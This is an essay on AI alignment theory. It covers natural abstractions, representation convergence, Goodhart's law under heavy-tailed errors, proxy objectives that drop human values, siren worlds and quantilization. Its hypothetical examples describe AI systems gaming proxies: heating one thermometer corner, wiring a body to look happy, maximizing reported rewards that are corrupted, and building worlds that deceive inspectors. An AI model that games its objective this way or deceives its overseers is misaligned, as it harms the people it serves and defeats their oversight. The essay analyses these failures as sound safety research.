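This disagreement matters most in extreme states. People often judge how someone feels by imagining themselves in that person's place, while an AI could learn to infer it from outward signs and brain activity. In ordinary circumstances, the two methods would give nearly the same answers. They could easily disagree about the wired body, because people who imagine being unconscious don't imagine being happy. An AI that models how people make this judgement would get the case right, but it needs that model only if something in its training depends on such cases.

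### Better predictions and different concepts

Natural abstraction would also give less protection if very accurate prediction required concepts that people don't have. One commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post believes that any world model with much smaller errors than ours has to divide up the world differently. The commenter compares people to a four-year-old who thinks the government does bad things because there are evil people in it, and that replacing them with good people would solve the problem. An adult can follow this reasoning and still think it has little to do with how governments work. Similarly, a very capable AI might understand our concept of happiness but think it makes sense only within a mistaken picture of the world.

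This commenter expects powerful AIs to end up with models of the world that resemble one another's but not ours. Evidence that AIs converge with each other therefore can't settle whether they converge with people.

Wentworth gave the extreme example of an AI that models everything in terms of quantum fields. Its simulation includes people, but its reasoning doesn't use any human concepts. Somebody objected that such an AI would still have to understand people's questions to answer them. Wentworth, arguing for a view he doesn't hold, replied that it wouldn't. The AI could simulate the consequences of each sound its loudspeaker could make, then make the one that led to its target outcome. It could pass an exam by predicting what the grader would mark as correct, without considering what the questions meant.

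Another commenter explained why this could be dangerous. Suppose developers train the quantum-field AI to act as a certain philosopher would approve. While the philosopher is there, the AI can predict a real person's reactions. When it later acts where no philosopher is present, "the philosopher would approve" no longer refers to any event, so the AI has to rely on whatever it used to identify approval in training. This might be the sound waves in one part of a room, or the state of the computer memory that held the philosopher's books, since both fitted the training data perfectly. After the philosopher leaves, the AI can still maximize a pattern of sound waves in the room, even though that pattern may have nothing to do with moral philosophy.

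The commenters agreed that no real computer could run this AI. A limited system has to compress information, which makes concepts like "tree" useful. A machine-learning engineer in the discussion also argued that an AI trained on huge amounts of English would learn a reliable translation between its own concepts and ordinary language. That seems right for today's language models, which can explain human concepts very well, but it is less clear that the translation would stay reliable in situations no one has written about.

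### When two agents' concepts must translate

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaced some of these intuitions with a theorem. In its setup, Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment, possibly with very different latent variables. The theorem concerns when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent variable contains hers, whatever variable he uses.

The theorem assumes that they agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts, X1 and X2, and that they give every combination of the two the same probability. It also assumes mediation, which means that each agent's latent variable, written Λ, accounts for the whole connection between the parts. Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X2 by looking at X1:

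P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ)

Alice can then guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. Any small region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, one region provides no further information about another some distance away. The bias of a die is another example, with the first 500 rolls as X1 and the next 500 as X2.

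Alice can work out her variable from X1 alone or from X2 alone, so the two parts share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain hers. Conversely, if Alice could not work out her variable from X1, Bob could choose X1 itself as his latent variable, since it trivially accounts for the connection between X1 and X2, and his variable would not contain hers. The same argument applies to X2. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

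The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with 1,000 more flips. The two batches almost always have the same majority side unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side of the other. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits (2 × 0.058).

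If Alice is a person and Bob an AI, this partly answers Yudkowsky, because the theorem doesn't assume that their minds work alike. The human concept can be worked out from the AI's internal variables, however strange they are, if the AI makes the same predictions as the person and its variables fully account for the connection between the two parts. But the theorem only guarantees that a translation exists. The translation could be very complicated, and the theorem doesn't imply that the AI uses the translated concept to choose its actions. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

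Happiness also may not meet the conditions for a natural latent. Suppose a friend has a cold all weekend. She will sound hoarse on both Saturday and Sunday whether or not she is happy, so happiness doesn't account for the whole connection between her behavior on the two days. A larger variable that includes the cold might, but then her behavior on each day would have to reveal all of that variable. Wentworth and Lorell say that many situations have no natural latent and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. Critics in the comments on *The Plan 2025 Update* doubt that the idea amounts to a theory of concepts. One says it lumps together objects, such as a particular tree, and categories, such as trees in general. Another compares the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy.

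### What changes when an optimizer acts

The theorem's conditions all refer to a single probability distribution, which Alice and Bob agree on. The approximate version averages errors over that distribution, so very rare states hardly affect the result. Suppose a person's concept of happiness and an AI's agree in every state except the wired body, which has a probability of one in a billion. The person calls it unhappy and the AI calls it happy. If about half of all other states are happy, someone who knows the AI's judgment has only about 30 billionths of a bit of uncertainty about the person's. That is about two million times smaller than the 0.058 bits in Carol's example, and any practical test would count it as near-perfect agreement.

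An optimizer that can produce the wired body changes the distribution. The theorem is still true, but its conditions may not hold for the new distribution even though they held before the optimizer acted, so someone would have to show that they do.

Natural abstractions can fail in extreme states, even one as natural as temperature. Suppose that a room is always close to equilibrium, with its corners never more than half a degree apart. People and AIs would all form the concept of "the temperature of the room" and agree about it almost perfectly. Now someone asks an AI to make the room as warm as possible, and the AI judges the result by a thermometer in one corner. It points a powerful heater at that corner and leaves the window open beside the bed. The thermometer reads 60 degrees, while the air around the person in bed is at 8.

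The person and the AI can agree about all the physics, including the temperature in each corner, but a single number is no longer a good summary of the whole room. In the theorem's terms, f1(X1) and f2(X2) used to be equal and no longer are, so redundancy has failed. This is model splintering, and it happens here to a concept that nearly every learner would form. The AI didn't have to start with an odd concept, since measuring the temperature in one corner was a good way to measure the temperature of the room until somebody heated that corner.

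The body wired with electrodes is a similar case, because the electrodes separate signs of happiness that normally occur together. Before the electrodes, a learner that inferred happiness from the person's smile would have agreed with one that inferred it from what the person remembered the next day.

An AI could also use this failure of redundancy as a warning, by monitoring signs that usually agree and noticing when they stop agreeing, as they do when one corner of the room is much hotter than another. But this works only if it monitors the right signs. The operation on the wired body strengthens the smile, the voice and the brain activity together, so an AI that compares only these three would see them agree. It would also have to compare them with something the operation destroys, such as later memories or the ability to answer questions.

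These examples only partly undermine premise 2. If happiness is close to a natural abstraction, far fewer of the variables that fit familiar states will be badly wrong in nearby states, and it becomes more plausible that, as Armstrong hopes, an AI could identify something close to the goal its developers intended. But concepts are natural because certain regularities hold, and an optimizer can often break a regularity more easily than it can produce more of what people want.

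### Do networks converge?

Researchers have directly tested whether different networks form the same internal representations. The best-known proposal, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024), is that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the reasoning is that pictures and texts are partial views of a single reality, so networks that learn either kind of data well should approach a representation of that reality. Most of the evidence in the 2024 paper compares networks with other networks, and it mentions similarity to human brains only briefly, as additional support.

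To compare two networks, researchers give them matching inputs, such as photographs to one and their captions to the other. Global measures compare the overall arrangement of the inputs inside each network. Local measures check whether each input's nearest neighbors in one network are also its nearest neighbors in the other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in such comparisons. With a fixed number of inputs, global measures give higher scores to wider networks, whose representations contain more numbers, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match well by chance. Local measures suffer much less from the first fault. If each input has 10 neighbors among 1,001 inputs, two unrelated networks will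 share about 10/1,000, or 1%, of them, whatever the networks' width.

To correct for both faults, Gröger and colleagues kept one network's results in place and shuffled which input each of the other's results belonged to, which destroys any real relationship. They repeated this many times to measure how high the scores go by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. When a comparison used the best-matching layers, they also picked the best match in each shuffled trial. After this correction, the apparent global convergence largely disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still agreed substantially on which inputs are neighbors, though not on how far apart the neighbors are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

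Shared neighborhoods are evidence for natural abstraction. A network trained on captions and one trained on photographs would be unlikely to agree on which scenes are alike unless the scenes themselves imposed some structure on both. But this agreement is about relations among inputs that the researchers supplied. Two networks could agree on which inputs are close together and still arrange them differently overall, so their representations could diverge far from those inputs. An optimizer that keeps raising a score moves away from the inputs on which the networks agreed.

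Other tests also support limited convergence. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained networks with the same design on completely different sets of tasks. Networks that learned two or three tasks each had more similar representations than those that learned only one, with a global similarity score of about 0.85 out of 1 in several layers. The single-task networks performed their task about as well. This suggests that varied demands push learners toward the same concepts, which is encouraging because general-purpose AIs face very varied demands. However, the paper is only a partial test because it didn't vary the network design.

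*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the similarity between models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models with random parameters were more similar to each other than trained ones, so much of the measured similarity comes from the models' shared design. This weakens Wentworth's 2020 inference, drawn from trees, that a concept found in many networks must come from the world. He had in mind networks with different designs, but most leading language models today are similar in design.

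### Shared structure and shared meaning

Even a perfect match between two networks' representations wouldn't show that they represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this point using what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a signal in an animal's brain becomes active when the animal sees either a fly or a small black pellet. The signal might mean "fly", in which case responding to pellets is a mistake, or it might mean "fly or pellet". If the animal has never seen a pellet, its behavior won't show which. The paper warns that without another way to determine what a representation is about, researchers risk mistaking an accidental correlation for real representation. Similarly, a signal for "happy" and one for "happy or wired to look happy" would be active in the same familiar states, and the networks containing them could look identical under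 any similarity measure.

More direct evidence on whether AI concepts match human ones came in 2024, when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to break down a network's activity into many separate features. Many of the features looked like things people have words for. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge and was connected with San Francisco, Alcatraz and other bridges. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* took this as fairly conclusive evidence that Wentworth was right.

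The OpenAI paper had analyzed GPT-4, and its first author replied that people were overrating such results. A feature in the older model GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it ignored most uses of that word and turned out to respond to phrases like "don't stop". Features often look clear in the examples that activate them most strongly but much less clear in the rest. GPT-4 restricted to 16 million extracted features predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power, so the features missed much of what GPT-4 had learned.

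The feature matches the human concept best in the examples that activate it most. This doesn't contradict the argument about extreme states, because those examples come from ordinary text, and nobody searched for an artificial input that would activate the feature even more. The photographs that AlexNet labeled most confidently also looked like what the labels said.

None of these comparisons between networks tested inputs that an optimizer had chosen to be extreme. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which proposes an explanation of why networks' representations match, grants that one can hardly expect meaningful agreement on inputs far from the training data. Most work on the hypothesis has also used fixed pictures and texts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that few researchers have asked whether networks that predict the results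 of *actions* converge, and those are the networks that an AI would plan with. The closest test at an extreme is still the metamer experiment, in which pictures built to produce nearly the same activity as a photograph in a network's last stages often looked like noise to people.

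## Whether a more accurate model of value is enough

If many learners converge on roughly the same concept of happiness, an AI's variable will be close to the human concept but not identical to it. Developers could then try to close the gap with more data and larger networks. Whether that would be enough depends on premise 4, that the states where A is highest are disproportionately ones where A and H differ. Several researchers have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which A = H + e, where e is the error, and an optimizer picks states with higher and higher A. The harm depends less on the usual size of the error than on how often the error is enormous.

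### When a harder search still helps

Suppose H has a normal distribution across the available states, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose e is also normal, with an average of 0 and a variance of s², and has nothing to do with H. Then the average H among states with a given score is

E[H | A] = A / (1 + s²)

States that score 10 have an average H of 8 if s² is 0.25, and of 1 if s² is 9. Picking the highest score is still the best policy in the second case, as it was in the earlier example where H and the error had equal spreads.

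*Photons = Tokens*, a 2026 paper that draws analogies between physics and AI, gives the same result for a search that keeps the best of N options. In its model, the score rises by roughly √(2 ln N), up to a constant factor, and the genuine share of that gain is the squared correlation between the score and the goal. Going from a thousand options to a million multiplies the gain by about 1.4 and leaves the genuine share unchanged. The paper concludes that stronger optimization "does not help", but in its model the genuine gain also grows by a factor of about 1.4.

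But errors may well depend on H. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this when H and the error are normally distributed. If H has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then H rises on average by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each point of score. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.67 when c is 0. It falls to 0.62 when c is 0.3, where A tends to overrate good states, and rises to 0.78 when c is −0.3. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this situation benign because the average H keeps rising, even though A becomes an ever poorer guide to which of the top-scoring states is better.

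They assume that H varies more than the error. If the error varies more and mostly raises the scores of bad states, H can fall as A rises. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, H falls by 0.25 points on average for each extra point of A. But A and H are then negatively correlated in ordinary states too, so a simple test would reveal the problem. Under a normal distribution, the relationship between A and H is the same at the extremes as in the middle, whereas people who expect concept divergence think it changes.

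### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. For example, wealth has a heavy tail and height does not, since many people are ten times as rich as the average person but nobody is ten times as tall.

An invented error of this kind is X − 1.5, where X is a random number that is at least 1 and exceeds any larger value v with probability 1/v³. Subtracting 1.5 makes the error average zero, and its variance is 0.75. The table compares it with a normal error with the same variance, so both versions of A have a correlation of about 0.76 with H.

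| Score A | Average H, normal error | Average H, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 11.4 | 0.2 |

The heavy-tailed version is slightly better than the normal one at a score of 2 but almost useless at 20. A state can score 10 because its H is very high or because its error is very large. An H above 5 occurs in about one state in 3.5 million, while an error above 10 occurs in about one in 1,500, so nearly all the states that score 10 have an ordinary H and a large error. They are also easy to find, since about one state in 1,500 scores above 10, compared with one in 50 trillion when the error is normal.

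El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved general results of this kind. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the score further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. To tell which applies, they use the correlation between score and goal among only the top-scoring options. A correlation near zero means weak Goodhart, and a negative one means strong. In the table, a power law is a distribution, like that of the invented error, where the chance of exceeding a value falls as a power of that value.

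| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Result of pushing the score up |
|---|---|---|
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential, with a lighter tail than a power law | The goal rises, then levels off (weak) |
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, and the correlation fades very slowly |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of all options (strong) |
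| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The score remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal's | The correlation turns negative (strong) |

So heavy tails don't do harm by themselves. They do harm when the error has a heavier tail than the goal.

In all five cases the error is independent of the goal, and the average goal among the top scorers never drops below the average of all options. Whether this is reassuring depends on how good the average option is. The average week in the worked example has an H of 5.75, but a random arrangement of all the matter an AI could rearrange contains no people. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith writes that if the link between the right values and the slightly wrong ones breaks down across a vast space, the point that scores highest on the slightly wrong values should be about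 as good as a random one. He adds that this argument isn't airtight, because someone would still have to explain when and why the link breaks.

The results get worse if the error depends on the goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower. Pushing the score up then drives the goal toward minus infinity. The wired body has the same structure, because the largest error occurs where H is zero. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's milder version, the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger where the goal is smaller. For one setting of the tail, options that score above 10 have an average goal of about 0.01, and those that score above 100 have an average of about 0.0001. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, because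 large errors are then more concentrated among options with a very low goal.

A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such errors can arise without anyone putting them in by hand. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose taste drifts toward whatever they have already seen. The developers' measure gets the user's original taste right but treats it as ten times more resistant to drift than it is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. But as in real systems, the algorithm changes the person it serves, and a small misjudgment about that change feeds back on itself.

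### Accuracy on average and accuracy where the optimizer goes

Developers usually report how accurate a model is on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be at a given correlation when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law. At a correlation of 0.99, selecting a smaller group than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995. When the goal also has a heavy tail, selection can become counterproductive at a much stricter cutoff, which in one of their examples is about the top one in four million.

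More generally, a low average error allows large errors in rare states. If the average size of the error over familiar states is δ, a state with probability p can have an error as large as δ/p. With an average error of 0.01, the error in a state with a probability of one in a billion could be 10 million points. To guarantee an error of at most 1 point in that state, developers would need an average error of at most one billionth. However low a realistic test error is, an optimizer might be able to reach a state so rare that the test error doesn't guarantee accuracy there.

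The bound δ/p is a worst case, and a model with a tiny average error will usually have a much smaller error than that in rare states. But someone who trusts the model there is relying on how it generalizes rather than on its test results.

### Leaving out part of what people value

So far the error has been random. A model of value can also be wrong systematically, by leaving out some of the things people care about.

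*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world by a list of attributes, all of which people value. Limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot optimizes a score that includes only some of the attributes. In the paper's example, a content recommendation service has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score because these are easier to measure.

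Suppose the service starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. At first, optimizing the score raises the total, which reaches its highest possible value of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the score can still rise, so the robot keeps optimizing until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

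Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, however much people care about it. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve something in the score. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the true value falls arbitrarily low. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough.

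In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that these conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary for a proxy to do harm. They aren't sufficient because an omitted attribute may have a minimum that isn't very low. In his example, happiness x and beauty y matter equally, and only states with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 are possible. Maximizing happiness alone leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, the minimum for beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started at 3 and 3, but rises slightly from 4 for someone who started at 2 and 2. The conditions aren't necessary because they require value to have no lowest point, and proxies can clearly do harm even when it has one.

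Neth offers two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum in the best possible states. Maximizing the proxy then never leads to the best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is also above its minimum now, and any state that reduced it to the minimum would be worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. For example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications may gain at first by publishing somewhat less significant work, but it will end up with journals full of variations on the same paper, which is worse than where it began.

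These conditions seem likely to hold for human life, where most people already have some freedom, company and health and would not give up any of them entirely. But Neth's results concern the long run. They don't show how soon the harm starts, and some proxies may be worth using for a long time before it does.

The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete for resources. An optimizer has no reason to reduce an attribute that takes no resources from the ones it is maximizing. Carlsmith may have had this in mind when he dismissed the general slogan, computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that optimizers often push the variables missing from their objective to extreme values. In the wired body, consciousness competes with the signs of joy because a conscious person sometimes frowns.

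This gives developers reason to worry more about missing ingredients than about average accuracy. A variable for happiness that slightly misjudges every ingredient may be safer than one that gets nearly all of them exactly right but omits consciousness. An AI trained on a vast amount of human writing has probably at least encountered any given ingredient, as Grace argued about boredom.

### Worlds that only look good

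An AI's model of value could match its training target perfectly and still be wrong, because the target itself can be wrong. If developers train the model on what people say about outcomes, then with unlimited data it would converge on people's judgments, including their mistakes.

Armstrong imagines an AI that designs a "siren world", which is as attractive as possible to anyone who inspects it but where conditions are in fact terrible. The AI serves only to show that such worlds are possible. Even without it, a thorough enough search for the world that people would rate highest can find a siren world, which will outrank the good worlds because it looks better. Armstrong uses the name "marketing worlds" for worlds that come out on top because of their appearance, though no one designed them to deceive.

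The result depends heavily on the breadth of the search. Suppose one possible world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren world. A search through 10^105 worlds will find about 100,000 acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren. A search through all possible worlds will find a siren and choose it.

Critics objected that the argument shows only that a world can look wonderful and be terrible, not that a world that looks wonderful is less likely to be good than one that looks fairly good. In everyday life, the opposite is usually true. The best reply is that looking good and being good compete for resources. A world that puts everything into its appearance can look better than one that uses most of its resources on its inhabitants, for the same reason that the recommender beats a balanced service on the recommender's own score. The size of this effect depends on how hard it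 is to fake a good world, and faking takes more resources if inspectors can stay for a year and talk to anybody in private.

If A were a perfect model of H, the error would be zero everywhere, premise 4 would be false, and the wired body would score 0. An AI that maximized A would still need to predict which state each plan leads to, and it would tend to pick plans whose effects it had overrated, which is an ordinary problem of prediction.

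The larger difficulty is that H is happiness, and people also value other things. An AI with a flawless concept of happiness could give everyone real, conscious, unending bliss and take away their friendships, their projects and any contact with the truth, because its score would include only happiness. A model that is safe to maximize would need far more than a good concept of happiness. It would have to represent perfectly everything people value, correctly weighed, including in situations where people have no settled view.

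### Whether the errors will shrink

A model of value doesn't have to be perfect if its errors shrink fast enough. In the normal case, cutting the error variance s² from 1 to 0.01 raises the share of a high score that reflects real value from 50% to 99%. In the experiments with gold and proxy models, larger reward models also delayed the point at which optimization became harmful.

Making the model more accurate also helps when its errors are heavy-tailed, but a wide enough search can still find large errors. In the invented example, about one state in 275 has an error above 5. If developers make every error ten times smaller, that falls to about one in 137,000, and if they make every error a hundred times smaller, to about one in 126 million. Each tenfold improvement therefore protects against a search several hundred times as wide. Whether this is enough depends on how fast accuracy improves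 compared with how fast AIs widen their searches.

In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect an AI's accuracy about values to lag behind its accuracy about the world. If an AI has a false belief about the world, reality "hits back" when the bridge falls down or the prediction fails, and the AI learns. Nothing comparable happens when an AI's values match people's in every test but differ elsewhere. This asymmetry is real but smaller than it sounds, because what people would say about a situation is a matter of fact, and mistakes in predicting it do come to light. However, this happens only in situations people actually encounter, and it corrects only what the AI knows, which need not be what it acts on.

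Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that some error will always remain because a network has limited size, it learns from a finite sample, and training stops before finding the best solution. For example, an image model that has learned to associate insects with leaves may fail to recognize an insect on an unusual background. They expect such failures to remain possible as models and datasets grow. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimization will cause a breakdown, they conclude that there has to be a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI.

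They are right that the error won't be zero, but what matters here is whether its tail is heavier than the goal's. On this they say only that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default, because the conditions for milder outcomes are narrow. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in practice. The reward model that scored gibberish above good answers is one discouraging example. It also shows that such measurements are hard to make, because only a deliberate search exposed its errors.

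Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model an AI that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. They consider situations where nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless and the present state of the world is much better. An AI that acts at random is harmless, as an untrained humanoid robot simply falls over. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score makes the world unrecognizable. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between the values of these two outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI avoids catastrophe only if its score contains a prohibitively large amount of information about what people want. Less capable AIs that optimize the same score can do a lot of good.

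This is less discouraging if the information can come from sources other than comparisons between outcomes. One comparison conveys at most one bit, so a million convey at most a million bits. Human writing contains far more, and a network trained on it may already have learned most of what the score would have to include. The difficulty would then be getting that knowledge into the score the AI maximizes.

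Several imperfect models together may do better than one if developers combine them sensibly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average is as heavy-tailed as its most heavy-tailed member. Suppose four of five models give the wired body 0 and the fifth gives it 50. The average is 10, which is higher than the wedding's 8.7, but the median is 0, so using the median would rank the wedding higher. The median helps only if most of the models score the case correctly, though. Five models that all learned happiness from smiles, voices and brain activity would probably all score the wired body too high.

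### Whether the argument proves too much

If an AI's values must match ours exactly before it is safe to let it optimize, then it may not be safe to let other people optimize either. One sign of this was that Fernandez and Erdil expected their own best possible universes to differ. Carlsmith develops this into a challenge to the argument about extreme optimization. The argument applies to any difference in values, so it seems to imply that differences between humans are dangerous too.

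Some people would be content to repeat one perfect experience forever, or to live inside a machine that simulates a good life. Yudkowsky has used both as examples of futures that lose nearly all value. If these people would still hold their views after long reflection, then by his standard they are no better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless goal. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree slightly about the best kind, and each faction would see the other's universe as nearly worthless. A person's values also change after a book or a love affair, so this reasoning ultimately implies that people can trust only themselves at the present moment.

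One reply is that people's values would converge if they thought long enough, since they share bodies, genes and cultures. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Another reply is that selfish and partial desires saturate, so once people have enough for themselves and their families, their remaining wishes may be more generous and more alike. Carlsmith answers that if saturation solves the problem for people, developers might be able to build AIs whose values saturate too.

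Another response is to accept that the argument may be right about both humans and AIs, and that perhaps no human being is fit to optimize the universe alone. This is less absurd than it sounds, because nobody has ever held such power, and people have good reasons for not wanting anyone to. But Carlsmith thinks a great many people would use that power to produce something far better than a universe of paperclips. If he is right, small differences in values are not always fatal, and the error between two people's values has a thinner tail than the pessimistic argument requires. That would also be some evidence about AIs that learn their values from people, though weaker evidence, since an AI may differ from us in ways that no two people differ from each other.

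Carlsmith instead argues that the frightening part of the story is that one agent becomes dictator and then optimizes extremely hard, which would be frightening whoever the agent was. People with different values live together because laws, rivals and mutual need limit what each can do. On this view, alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. But he warns that many different AIs, all indifferent to people, might leave people no better off than one would, because adding AIs with random values does little to help if very few sets of values are good for people. Some agents who care about people need enough power to protect them.

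A commenter on the essay thought that even this proves too much. By that reasoning, if adding powerful agents with different values is always bad for those already here, then ordinary population growth is bad for everyone alive, since it reduces each person's share of power. The commenter doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion, and also doubted that adding AIs slightly more capable than people would make people worse off, as long as the AIs weren't warlike and didn't unite against humans. The comparison is fair for AIs that depend on human customers, laws and cooperation, but much weaker for AIs that could do without them, because newborn people grow up needing what other people make.

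## Quantilization as a limit on optimization

A wide enough search can find errors even in a very accurate model of value, so developers could limit the search. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a precise way to do this in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). Her method starts from a base distribution, which is a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those a person would take. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution instead of taking the single best option.

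### How a quantilizer chooses

Suppose an AI looks after the person with flu, and the developers trust the judgement of good nurses. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then works in three steps:

1. It starts from the plans a good nurse might choose, each with its probability. Say there are 100, all equally likely.
2. It ranks them by their score on A.
3. It picks one of the top ten at random.

If the plans aren't equally likely, the quantilizer goes down the ranking until the plans' probabilities add up to q, then divides each of those probabilities by q. With q = 1, it imitates the nurses. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring plan that any nurse might choose.

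Picking at random among high-scoring options helps because a few false scores can make a maximizer lose most of the reward available to it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents in a world where the reported reward is false in a few states. An agent that maximizes reported reward can stay permanently in one of those states and lose nearly all the true reward it could have had. The same can happen to an agent that treats reported reward only as evidence about true reward, because it may have no way to learn which states have false rewards. But if ten states have a reported reward above 0.9 out of 1, and at most two of those rewards are false, an agent that picks among the ten at random gets a true reward above 0.9 at least 80% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten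 apple, where the pick is very likely safe.

### The guarantee

Let B(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. In the flu example, each of the top ten plans goes from 1% to 10%, and the other ninety go to zero. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q

Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm in an action that A fails to count. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

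Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most the base distribution's expected cost divided by q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's result, gives two examples. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01, it is at most 100 times.

This derivation never uses A, so the bound holds however bad A is, and nobody has to know where A and H differ. Using a quantilizer requires trust only in the base distribution, whereas relying on AIs to share natural concepts, or on better training to make A accurate, requires trusting A in states that nobody has checked.

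Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee gets a higher average score. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before would break the bound in the case where only that action caused harm. Each action's probability is therefore capped, and a quantilizer gets the highest average score by giving each action its maximum probability, starting from the top of the ranking, until no probability is left.

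Other compromises between imitating people and maximizing a score lack this protection. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers an AI that maximizes a weighted sum of the two aims. When the range of actions is continuous, such an AI still settles on a single action, and nothing limits how bad that action can be. Developers of language models usually add a penalty on KL divergence, which limits the average distance from the base distribution but not the distance for any single action.

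### What the bound allows

In the five-week example, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 picks the wedding nearly every time and raises the probability of the wired body only from one in a billion to about four in a billion. With q = 0.01, that probability is one in ten million. Doubling the push toward high scores in the image-generator method made the wired body almost certain, whereas halving q can at most double its probability.

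The bound is weaker when the base distribution is less safe. Suppose one in 100,000 actions drawn from it causes a catastrophe. With q = 0.01, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 100 times as high, or one in 1,000 per decision. Over 1,000 decisions the bound allows one expected catastrophe, so it no longer gives any useful assurance. An AI service that made a million decisions a day would make 1,000 in about a minute and a half.

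The true rate may be far lower than the bound. Many catastrophic actions also look bad to A, so the quantilizer drops them with the other low-scoring actions. The rate reaches the bound only if every catastrophic action is among the top-scoring ones.

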